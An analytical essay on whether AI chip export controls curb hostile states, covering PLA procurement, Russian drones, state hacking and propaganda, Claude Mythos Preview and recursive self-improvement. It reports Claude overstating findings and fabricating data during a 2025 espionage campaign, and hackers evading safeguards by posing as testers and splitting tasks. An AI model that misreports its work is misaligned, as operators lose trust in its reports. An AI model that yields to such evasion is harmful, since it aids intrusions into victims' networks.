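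Patents are another kind of evidence, since they describe hardware that researchers say they have used. Reuters found that over two years, the National University of Defense Technology and seven other defence-linked universities filed 35 patent applications that mentioned the A100 and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters could not tell whether the universities had bought the A100s before the restrictions began, and a patent need not describe a working weapon.

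### Military-civil fusion

Several of these buyers rely on civilian suppliers, as the Chinese government intends. President Hu Jintao introduced "military-civil fusion" in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it a central part of defence policy. Military-civil fusion aims to let the PLA draw on the whole economy's technology and to make the defence industry more competitive by opening contracts to civilian firms. An earlier policy, under Deng Xiaoping, encouraged arms makers to produce civilian goods.

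*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) studies the PLA's AI suppliers using 2,857 notices of contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies had been founded after 2010. State-owned firms and defence research institutes still made up 11 of the 15 largest winners.

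The sums were small, with the 2,090 notices that gave a price totaling $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. A company that reports no state ownership may still have hidden ties to the state, and the study could not establish whether the fusion policy had caused the mix of suppliers. Other militaries also buy from civilian firms. The Pentagon's early AI project, Maven, was a large customer of Nvidia.

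Military-civil fusion complicates export controls because it makes it hard to tell military buyers from civilian ones. A young software company may sell to hospitals one month and to the PLA the next. The United States has not sanctioned the vast majority of the private firms and research institutions in the study, so an American exporter could check such a customer in good faith and find nothing wrong.

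### Russia's V2U drone

The clearest battlefield evidence comes from Russia's war against Ukraine. The V2U is a small Russian attack drone that carries a warhead of up to three kilograms about 40 to 60 kilometres. Ukrainian military intelligence, quoted in Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), says it can search for and select targets by itself.

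The drone's main computer is an Nvidia Jetson Orin on a Chinese-made circuit board. Nvidia sells the module to students and developers, and iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* gives its price as $249. According to Bondar, the drone reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available program from 2020 that locates objects in images. A camera supplies the images, and a laser altimeter helps the drone fly low without satellite navigation.

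The evidence that Russia's V2U drone operates without a human is good but incomplete. The drones that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, through which an operator could have intervened. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other link, so there was no signal to jam and apparently no way for an operator to take control. In one reported attack, in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then struck. Bondar treats this as a group decision by the drones, but the attack came before the recovered drones that lacked modems, so a person may have been involved. Most of the technical details also come from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, although its specialists can examine the wreckage.

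Cheaper drones with simpler AI may matter more. The Molniya, made of foam and plywood, initially cost about $300. An operator picks the target, and software tracks it in the camera's video even if jamming cuts the link. In September 2025, Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and 400 Lancets, which are more sophisticated and cost around $50,000 each. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that an upgraded version of the Iranian-designed Shahed drone also contained a Jetson computer.

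Russia has brought AI into its armed forces without competing to build the most advanced models. It adapts open-weight models from American, European and Chinese companies, and its national strategy sets a target of only one exaflop of computing capacity (a billion billion calculations a second) by 2030, up from 0.073. If the target refers to the 16-bit calculations common in AI, about a thousand Nvidia H100 chips would meet it.

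Russia faces far broader export restrictions than China, but they have not kept small American chips out of its drones. Bondar counted 705 AI-related components from Russian unmanned systems and found that American companies accounted for 57 per cent of the processors. Most were ordinary commercial electronics. Western drone makers also use Jetson computers, according to Calibre Defence, and it is very hard to keep such widely sold chips from one army.

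### How much chip controls can achieve

Defenders of controls argue that if China can buy advanced chips, the PLA will get them. Before 2022, American rules barred sales to known military users in China. Gregory Allen writes in CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* that American companies reliably obeyed these rules, but Chinese resellers passed the chips on to the military. Allen cites a CSET review of 21,088 military contracts from 2020, in which every purchase of AI chips specified an American product. CSET concluded in 2022 that bans on particular users were probably not enough and suggested controls based on the chips' technical characteristics. The October 2022 rules took that approach and applied it to all of China.

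The PLA can also benefit from chips it never acquires if a civilian company uses them to train an open-weight model that a military unit then downloads. McFaul and Bresnick point out that DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips and that, to their knowledge, commercial companies develop China's most capable models. Checks on the buyer cannot prevent this, because the buyer really is a civilian company. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told the Senate that military-civil fusion channels commercial models into military use. Chhabra spoke for Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies.

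Critics reply that most weapons don't need such advanced chips. An analyst quoted in the South China Morning Post's *New US export limits on AI chips won’t affect PLA immediately* said in 2023 that the PLA's active weapons mostly used 28- and 45-nanometre chips, many years behind the A100 and H100. In a March 2026 essay for RealClearMarkets, Michael Daugherty argued that many operational defence systems depend less on frontier training hardware than on optimised models and on making different systems work together. Nvidia, which wants to sell to China, says the country has "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications".

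The V2U and the Molniya are evidence for the critics' view of drones, and the same reasoning applies to much of target recognition. In an earlier study, CSET suggested that the PLA might also put AI directly into its weapons because its communication networks are vulnerable. When the PLA does want data-centre chips, a few dozen are often enough. Smugglers can supply those, or the government can give the PLA priority, as it can the police. A shortage would then mainly affect Chinese companies, hospitals and universities, which need far more chips and have less political influence.

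Simulation and weapons design are the best counterexample. The chips that train AI can also model hypersonic missiles and nuclear weapons, and Allen cites a *Wall Street Journal* finding that China's top nuclear weapons institute repeatedly bought American chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the buyers in WireScreen's data include units that work on nuclear-explosion simulations and war games. In July 2024 a PLA unit sought a supplier that could provide 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, equal to about 1,100 processor cores running for a year, as well as A100s or the older V100s.

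These military uses are serious, but they do not make the PLA dependent on the most advanced AI. Many physical simulations need more precise arithmetic than AI does, and they ran on supercomputers long before modern AI chips existed. China built the world's fastest supercomputer in 2016 with processors of its own design. The defence university's cluster is also small by AI companies' standards. If each of its 474 computers has eight chips, a common arrangement, the cluster has about 3,800 chips. Losing access to American chips would probably make this work slower and more expensive without stopping it.

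There is some evidence that American restrictions have hindered the Chinese military's work on AI. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at the National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters in 2024 that they had affected its AI research "to some degree". WireScreen, which does not defend lax enforcement, concludes that controls raised the cost of acquisition at every stage but did not cut the PLA off.

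The defenders' best argument therefore concerns the PLA's access to models more than its access to chips. If future command systems, cyber operations or weapons design need the most capable models, slowing China's AI companies will also slow the PLA. The tenders only partly support this argument, because some units are content with medium-sized models. The PLA laboratory wanted DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model, which is built on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Chip controls on China could not have prevented Meta from publishing Llama.

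Some critics would accept narrower controls for this reason. A March 2026 opinion article in The Washington Times proposed focusing controls on advanced training systems, very large clusters and sensitive military or surveillance uses. This would affect fewer ordinary civilian buyers, but military-civil fusion makes sensitive uses hard to police, and a model trained on a large civilian cluster may still reach the PLA.

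Difficulty putting AI to military use may hold the PLA back more than a shortage of chips. McFaul told the Taipei Times (2025) that the PLA would probably have trouble integrating commercial AI hardware into military systems. Probasco and colleagues similarly warn that having the best AI companies does not guarantee that the United States' armed forces will use AI better than the PLA. An army has to collect suitable data, test software under realistic conditions and teach officers when to trust it. If these are the PLA's main difficulties, a shortage of advanced chips will delay it less than the gap between American and Chinese models would suggest.

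## Hacking and propaganda by hostile governments

Hackers and propagandists can adopt AI faster than an army can, because they already work at computers and can use a new model on the day they open an account. Most of the evidence about how they use AI comes from the American companies that provide those accounts.

An AI company that can see the requests sent to its model can show that someone used it for an attack. It is much harder to show how much more damage the attackers did than they would have done without AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls this difference "uplift" and assesses it by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Measuring it properly would require a comparable operation carried out without AI, which investigators rarely have.

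### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its Claude model to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. The company had "high confidence" in this attribution, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The hackers targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

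The hackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model run programs as well as write text. They chose the targets, and Claude then surveyed the networks, looked for weaknesses, tested ways in, sorted the stolen data and kept notes so that another operator could take over. People approved the main steps, such as moving from survey to attack and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked on a stolen database for two to six hours, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

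Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but this does not show how many break-ins the operators would have managed by hand. They relied mostly on freely available security tools, so Claude added labour rather than new capabilities. Claude also "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims.

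Outsiders have reason to be cautious about the account because they can check little of it. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other investigators could look for in their own networks. It also promotes Claude as a tool for cyber defence, so it benefits if people believe AI has transformed hacking. But a company has little to gain from inventing a case in which spies misused its own product. The basic facts are probably right, but the estimate of 80 to 90 per cent depends on Anthropic's judgement of what counts as tactical work.

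### Later attacks on governments and companies

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and gives more evidence of damage. Its main espionage case involves a Russian-speaking operator whose methods match those of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took email records from at least eight organisations, a complete software kit for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority.

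They also used AI to check whether security products detected their malicious software and to rewrite it until it went undetected. Defenders used to gain time whenever they learned to detect a tool, because the attackers had to build another. Anthropic warns that capable attackers could now, "at least in theory", adapt faster than defenders can respond. This case is easier to check than the 2025 one, since Anthropic published technical indicators and Microsoft had described one of the methods in July.

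The thefts do not show how much AI helped the attackers, since Russian intelligence breached several US government departments in 2020, before language models could have contributed. The automatic rewriting of malicious software is better evidence that AI helps, because it lets attackers recover faster after they are discovered.

Anthropic found similar methods among criminals and lone activists. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes an operation, partly run by undergraduates at a Chinese university, that found more than a dozen possible "zero-days" (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about) in a month. If students can do this, restrictions aimed at hostile governments address only part of the danger. But Anthropic selected its most notable cases, so they do not show how common such attacks are.

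In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models specialised for cyber attacks were only months away (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now'*).

### How far AI-assisted propaganda spreads

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes people who hid behind seemingly independent organisations and journalists.

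The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, headed by a fictitious woman. Much of what the centre published was original work by local employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. But they mainly used it to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them making campaign material with its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

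Some of their stories spread widely. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the group released a fake recording of a state water company employee saying that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government issued a denial. In Ecuador, journalists had to rebut a video that falsely accused the government of recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5 on a six-point scale of impact and the Iranian one 4. Few campaigns rate above 1 or 2.

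The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered editors articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found almost 100 articles published or republished under these names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

The ratings are evidence that an operation reached people, which is only a first step towards influencing them. A denial shows that officials took a rumour seriously, but not how many people believed it or acted on it. An outlet's followers may never open a particular article. The operators' own reports are also doubtful evidence, since they were written to impress a superior.

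It is also unclear whether AI was responsible for the two operations' reach. OpenAI said that they "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. The Russian operation relied on employees who did genuine research, and the Iranian one relied on editors who accepted its articles. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said in a 2024 interview carried by LAist that AI can produce more text and better translations, but that propagandists still need a credible way to put this material in front of people.

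Other cases fit this explanation. The influence operations and scams in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) all used AI-generated content, but their results varied widely. *Cheap Tricks*, by Graphika, a company that studies online manipulation, describes operations that mass-produced poor material and attracted almost no engagement. This suggests that AI-written text alone is not enough to win an audience.

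AI may still help with distribution. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to prepare their pitches to editors as well as to polish the articles. AI also makes writing and translation cheaper, so a government can try more operations, and a few may succeed even if most fail. These are reasons to expect more propaganda, but the published cases do not show that AI has made it more persuasive.

### Why Claude Mythos Preview changed the argument

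The attacks described so far used AI mainly as extra labour. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. These included Amazon's cloud business, the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for their use of the model.

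Some security experts doubted that the model justified such precautions. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a 2026 forum post, Bruce Schneier even called the announcement a marketing stunt. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, separates two skills that an attacker needs and that the debate had often confused. One is finding a flaw in software. The other is exploiting it, which means working out how to use the flaw to crash a program or take control of it.

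Epoch AI found a clear jump in exploitation ability with Mythos Preview. It combined about 15 tests into a single index and compared scores with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute also reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done.

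The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 major organisations exceeded its 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. But Project Glasswing also brought a surge in spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software for transferring data, whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools.

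A security start-up called AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. This is weaker evidence against Mythos Preview than it may seem, because recognising a flaw in a suspicious piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws probably came from raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious.

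The security case is concerned with who gets such a model first. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built one before an American laboratory did, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to break further into critical American infrastructure.

A flaw is dangerous until defenders fix it, so a few months can matter a lot. Suppose defenders need four months to fix the flaws that a new model can find. If they get the model three months before a rival does, the rival has one month to exploit those flaws. If the rival gets it three months before they do, it has seven months. Real defenders are slower and less consistent, since many hospitals and utilities run old software that nobody updates. But the example shows why delaying a rival's access by even a short time could matter more in hacking than in facial recognition or drones, where older technology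 is often good enough.

The argument also holds only if defenders use their lead. With access to Mythos Preview, for example, Mozilla's developers fixed more security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 than in all of 2025. But such a lead is short. If the earlier trend continued, other frontier models would have reached Mythos Preview's level at exploitation by about November 2026. RUSI notes that some open-weight models are approaching the frontier on hacking tests, although closed models are still better at the most difficult exploitation. It also warns that focusing on the frontier may distract organisations from basic protections, such as secure logins and resistance to phishing (fake messages used to steal passwords).

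Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it campaigns for tighter chip controls. Its September report gives some support to RUSI's warning. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos or its general-release counterpart, Fable, and the Russian and Chinese operations did damage using less capable models. That may be because restricted access and safeguards worked. It also means the danger of a hostile government using a Mythos-level model is still a forecast, though one with better test evidence than most.

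### American accounts and Chinese models

The Chinese hackers of 2025 and the Russian hackers of 2026 used Claude, and the Russian and Iranian propagandists used ChatGPT. They could all send requests to American companies over the internet, so withholding advanced chips from their countries would not have stopped them. These cases are better evidence for screening users and monitoring accounts than for chip controls.

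Monitoring has to cover more than single requests. In 2025 the hackers posed as employees of security firms carrying out tests, and they divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. The sustained pattern of activity eventually exposed them. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims.

Monitoring can also reveal operations that do not depend on AI. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same person had asked it to edit status reports, from which OpenAI learned of a much larger effort to suppress dissent. OpenAI would not have seen any of this if the person had run a model on a private computer.

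Blocking whole countries is less reliable. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but the operators hid their location with VPNs. Some criminals used stolen access keys. According to Anthropic, the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. One of those customers was probably linked to the PLA.

The published cases also give a skewed picture of which models attackers use, since Anthropic and OpenAI can report only on their own. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that more skilled attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid being watched.

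Defenders of chip controls can reply that a state with its own frontier model, such as China, doesn't need an account with an American company. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) finds that Chinese models already have meaningful offensive abilities, although the firm sells cyber services and benefits from alarm. The report also says that by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous hacking tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. American companies cannot ban a user who runs a Chinese model on Chinese machines, but chip controls could still delay the training of a better model.

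Restrictions would do less to prevent attacks with a model that China already has. The 2025 hacking campaign peaked at several operations a second, which a modest number of servers could probably handle. Russia and Iran have no frontier developer, so losing American accounts should set them back more than it would China, but they can download Chinese open-weight models.

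## The argument that a lead in AI decides the balance of power

Some advocates of restriction make a more ambitious argument, which concerns relative power rather than particular things a hostile government might do with AI, such as repression, weapons and hacking. They think a country with even a modest lead in AI could pull so far ahead that its rivals would never catch up. If so, it matters who leads, even if nobody can predict how the leader would use the advantage.

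This idea influenced the restrictions from the start. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the chip controls of October 2022 partly to a fear that China would be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and would use it to gain "unspecified advantages". AGI means AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has tried to specify those advantages in a series of essays.

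### From chips to lasting power

The argument starts with the premise that training models with more compute makes them more capable. Amodei illustrates this with round numbers in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. Better methods keep lowering the cost of reaching each level, but companies spend the savings on training better models, so they still want more chips.

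Better models speed up AI research because they can write code, suggest experiments and analyse the results. Using AI to build better AI is called recursive self-improvement, and it could make progress accelerate. Experiments also need compute, so a developer with more chips can test more ideas. Anthropic argues that a lead in compute therefore "compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a lasting lead in AI.

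The last step in the argument is that better models lead to national power. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), imagines a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses. A government could assign ten million each to military strategy, making drones, weapons research, and so on. He suggests that a nation three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute describes two ways a lead in AI could change the balance of power. The leading country might invent a "wonder weapon" that overwhelms every defence, or its economy might grow fast enough to shift the distribution of power.

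### Two developers three months apart

Whether a small lead grows depends on whether better models speed up further research. Suppose the leader's best model scores 133 on some scale of ability and the follower's scores 100, which puts the follower three months behind. If both gain 11 points a month, the gap stays at 33 points. If each developer's models speed up its own research, so that both improve by 10 per cent a month, the gap in ability grows quickly.

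| | Steady: leader | Steady: follower | Gap | Compounding: leader | Compounding: follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 133 | 100 | 33 | 133 | 100 | 33 |
| After 12 months | 265 | 232 | 33 | 418 | 314 | 104 |
| After 24 months | 397 | 364 | 33 | 1,311 | 985 | 326 |

Even with compounding, the follower still reaches each level of capability three months after the leader. Self-improvement increases the advantage that a three-month lead provides, but it does not lengthen the lead.

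The lag itself grows only if something slows the follower down, such as a shortage of chips. If the follower improves by only 8 per cent a month, it needs almost 19 months to reach the level the leader reached in 12, so it is more than six months behind. After two years the lag is more than nine months. But a follower that can copy any new model within four months will never be more than four months behind, however much each advance speeds up the next.

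This helps explain why people who expect AI to improve itself also tend to want strict chip controls and measures against copying. The example assumes that progress continues at the same percentage rate, but if new ideas become harder to find, better models may only keep research from slowing down.

### Amodei's coalition and Anthropic's scenarios for 2028

In January 2025 Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get those chips, he wrote, the world would be "bipolar", with two AI powers, and China might take the lead by devoting more of its talent and money to military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have such models, at least for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, he argued, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a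 durable advantage". He said the aim of restricting chips was to prevent Chinese military dominance without denying China the benefits of AI in science and medicine. A writer at 404 Media objected that an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one were not the only choices.

In 2024, Amodei called for an American-led coalition to seek a clear advantage in powerful AI. His later *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes how it would work. Members would share chips and chipmaking machines freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate safety rules, share the economic benefits and defend each other against AI-enabled attacks. The coalition would start with democracies and admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until it included the whole world.

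Coalition members would also have to reject AI-powered repression. Amodei worries that a democratic government could use AI to seize power, so he proposes banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and stopping agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk. The case for a democratic lead depends on such limits, because a coalition that dropped them might use AI in the ways it fears China will.

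In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper based on these ideas, *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*. The paper estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and argued that the United States and its allies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months.

In the first scenario, Washington tightens its restrictions, and by 2028 the best American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, with the lead still growing. American AI runs much of the world economy, while Chinese AI companies find few foreign customers outside a small group of autocracies. In the second, Washington leaves gaps in its restrictions, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI faster than the United States does, its military hackers get further into foreign infrastructure, and its cheap models and data centres spread through poorer countries.

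Anthropic made three recommendations for reaching the first scenario:

- Stop chip smuggling, restrict China's use of foreign data centres and tighten controls on chipmaking machines.
- Restrict access to American models and deter distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.
- Promote exports of American AI.

The November 2026 rule on remote access has since addressed part of the first recommendation.

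Anthropic competes with the companies it wants restricted, and would gain if Chinese developers lost most of their foreign customers. That does not make its argument wrong, but its scenarios are illustrations from a company with a commercial interest in the restrictions, and it gave no probabilities for them.

The second scenario also shows why a lead in models might not be decisive. In it, China gains ground with slightly worse models because its companies, government and army adopt them faster, which Anthropic acknowledges could outweigh the deficit in the models. Anthropic also expects a government to field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". This is plausible for hacking but much less so for weapons, because the PLA may struggle to integrate commercial AI.

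David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, made a similar case to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) called AI the future "driving force" of economic growth, innovation and military affairs. He expected compute, where China is weakest, to be decisive. He supported bills to write chip export limits into law and to align allies' controls on chipmaking machines with American ones.

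As examples of the new warfare, Feith cited two operations from 2025, Israel's strikes on Iranian military and nuclear leaders and Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers. These operations show what precise intelligence and cheap drones can do, but they don't show that the attacker needed the world's best AI model.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence on this comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, which spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

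METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

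METR tentatively estimates that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

These findings support the claim that better models speed up research. They are weaker evidence that the gains compound, because a single doubling could be a one-off benefit, like a laboratory's gain from a better microscope. The gains compound only if the faster research produces models that speed up research again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a "naive extrapolation" puts full self-improvement less than a year away, but adds that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

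Outsiders cannot check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even insiders find it hard to tell how far automation has gone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

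The findings also do not show whether the gap between countries is growing, because METR studied only one American company. If AI speeds up Chinese research by the same amount, Chinese developers will stay the same number of months behind, though each month will represent more progress. They may well get some of this speedup, since Anthropic says they use American frontier models in their own research.

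### Gradual progress and dependence on American chips

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, rejects the idea of a sudden, decisive lead. At a conference in September 2026, he described recursive self-improvement as a collection of reasonable engineering methods, such as reinforcement learning and training on synthetic data. He complained that people were "weaponising" the term to suggest that the technology would spiral out of control, according to *黄仁勋发声* (2026), a Chinese report by 龙玥 (Long Yue). He said companies could use these methods internally but would still have to test a product before releasing it.

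Huang is right that the methods are familiar, but their effects can still compound. His point about testing answers fears about unsafe products. It does not settle who will lead, because a company can use a model for its own research long before releasing it.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) treats AI self-improvement as a spectrum. Developers have used AI for years to write code and make chips run more efficiently. "Full" self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help, is not yet possible but may be near. The disagreement is over whether reaching it would give the leader a decisive advantage or its effects would spread gradually.

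That disagreement also bears on whether selling chips to China gives the United States leverage. Huang wants Chinese developers to keep building on American technology. In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first. Developers might then optimize models for Chinese hardware, putting American suppliers at a disadvantage. Patel replied that a model like DeepSeek's could run on any company's chips and asked why that would change.

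If AI advances gradually, the United States could threaten for years to stop selling chips that Chinese companies depend on. If the decisive period lasts only a year or two, the threat is much less useful, because the United States cannot take back chips already sold or the models Chinese companies trained on them. Feith adds that those companies could use American chips to build cloud services and compete with American ones abroad.

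The leverage also depends on China's willingness to buy. Rhodium Group notes that Beijing is trying to do without American chips to become self-reliant, so China may refuse the dependence Huang hopes for. Huang has a commercial interest in his argument because Nvidia wants to sell to China, and Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its own argument.

### Copying and theft

Even a large lead may not last if rivals can copy it. OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to reason step by step, in September 2024. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which Amodei said "essentially replicates" what OpenAI had done. He thought rivals could catch up this quickly because the method was new and still cheap to apply, and he expected this to end once such training became more expensive.

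Chinese developers can also train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Feith calls it "the mass IP theft of the AI age", and Anthropic says it helps explain how Chinese companies have stayed close despite having fewer chips. If they are right, some of China's progress depends on American developers' work, and the American lead would probably grow if those developers could stop distillation. It would also mean that a head start has not been enough to keep rivals far behind.

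A developer can limit distillation by keeping its best model for internal use, though it then loses the income from selling access. Someone who stole the model's parameters would still have the same model immediately, without paying to train it, but would need chips to run it on a large scale. The decisive-lead argument therefore depends on computer security as well as export controls. Amodei accepts this and wants the law to require strong protection for the parameters of the most advanced models.

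### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

Even a country that gained a large and lasting lead in AI would still face rivals with nuclear weapons. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to change this.

Before nuclear weapons, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army to be able to destroy its cities. A nuclear-armed country can skip that step. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it extremely dangerous to invade. By the same reasoning, a country that used AI to become far richer and build vast swarms of drones still could not safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

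To escape this, the leader would need either to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons before it could use them or to stop almost all of them from arriving. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores, and hit them at nearly the same time. Nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. If it needed 1,000 independent steps to work, each with a 99.9 per cent chance, it would succeed only 37 per cent of the time. Planners would add backups, but the rival could add decoys and disconnect its weapons from computer networks.

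Near-perfect defence looks even harder. The rival could use missiles that change course unpredictably, send nuclear torpedoes or smuggle small bombs into the country in advance. Fearon's example of smuggling is Ukraine's attack using drones it had smuggled deep into Russia, the same attack Feith cited as a sign of AI's military importance.

Pimpale (2026) disagrees, arguing in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could make a disarming strike possible. In a companion essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he suggests that AI-assisted research could give a country the new weapons it would need for such a strike. He defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as the ability to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

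In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the two researchers point out that even a strike that destroyed 95 per cent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could leave enough weapons to do enormous damage. If the rival had 600 warheads, 30 would survive. Winter-Levy and Lalwani do think that scenarios of very rapid AI progress deserve more study. AI might also help the defender. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Edward Geist's argument that AI could become a "fog of war machine", better at deceiving an attacker than at revealing where weapons are.

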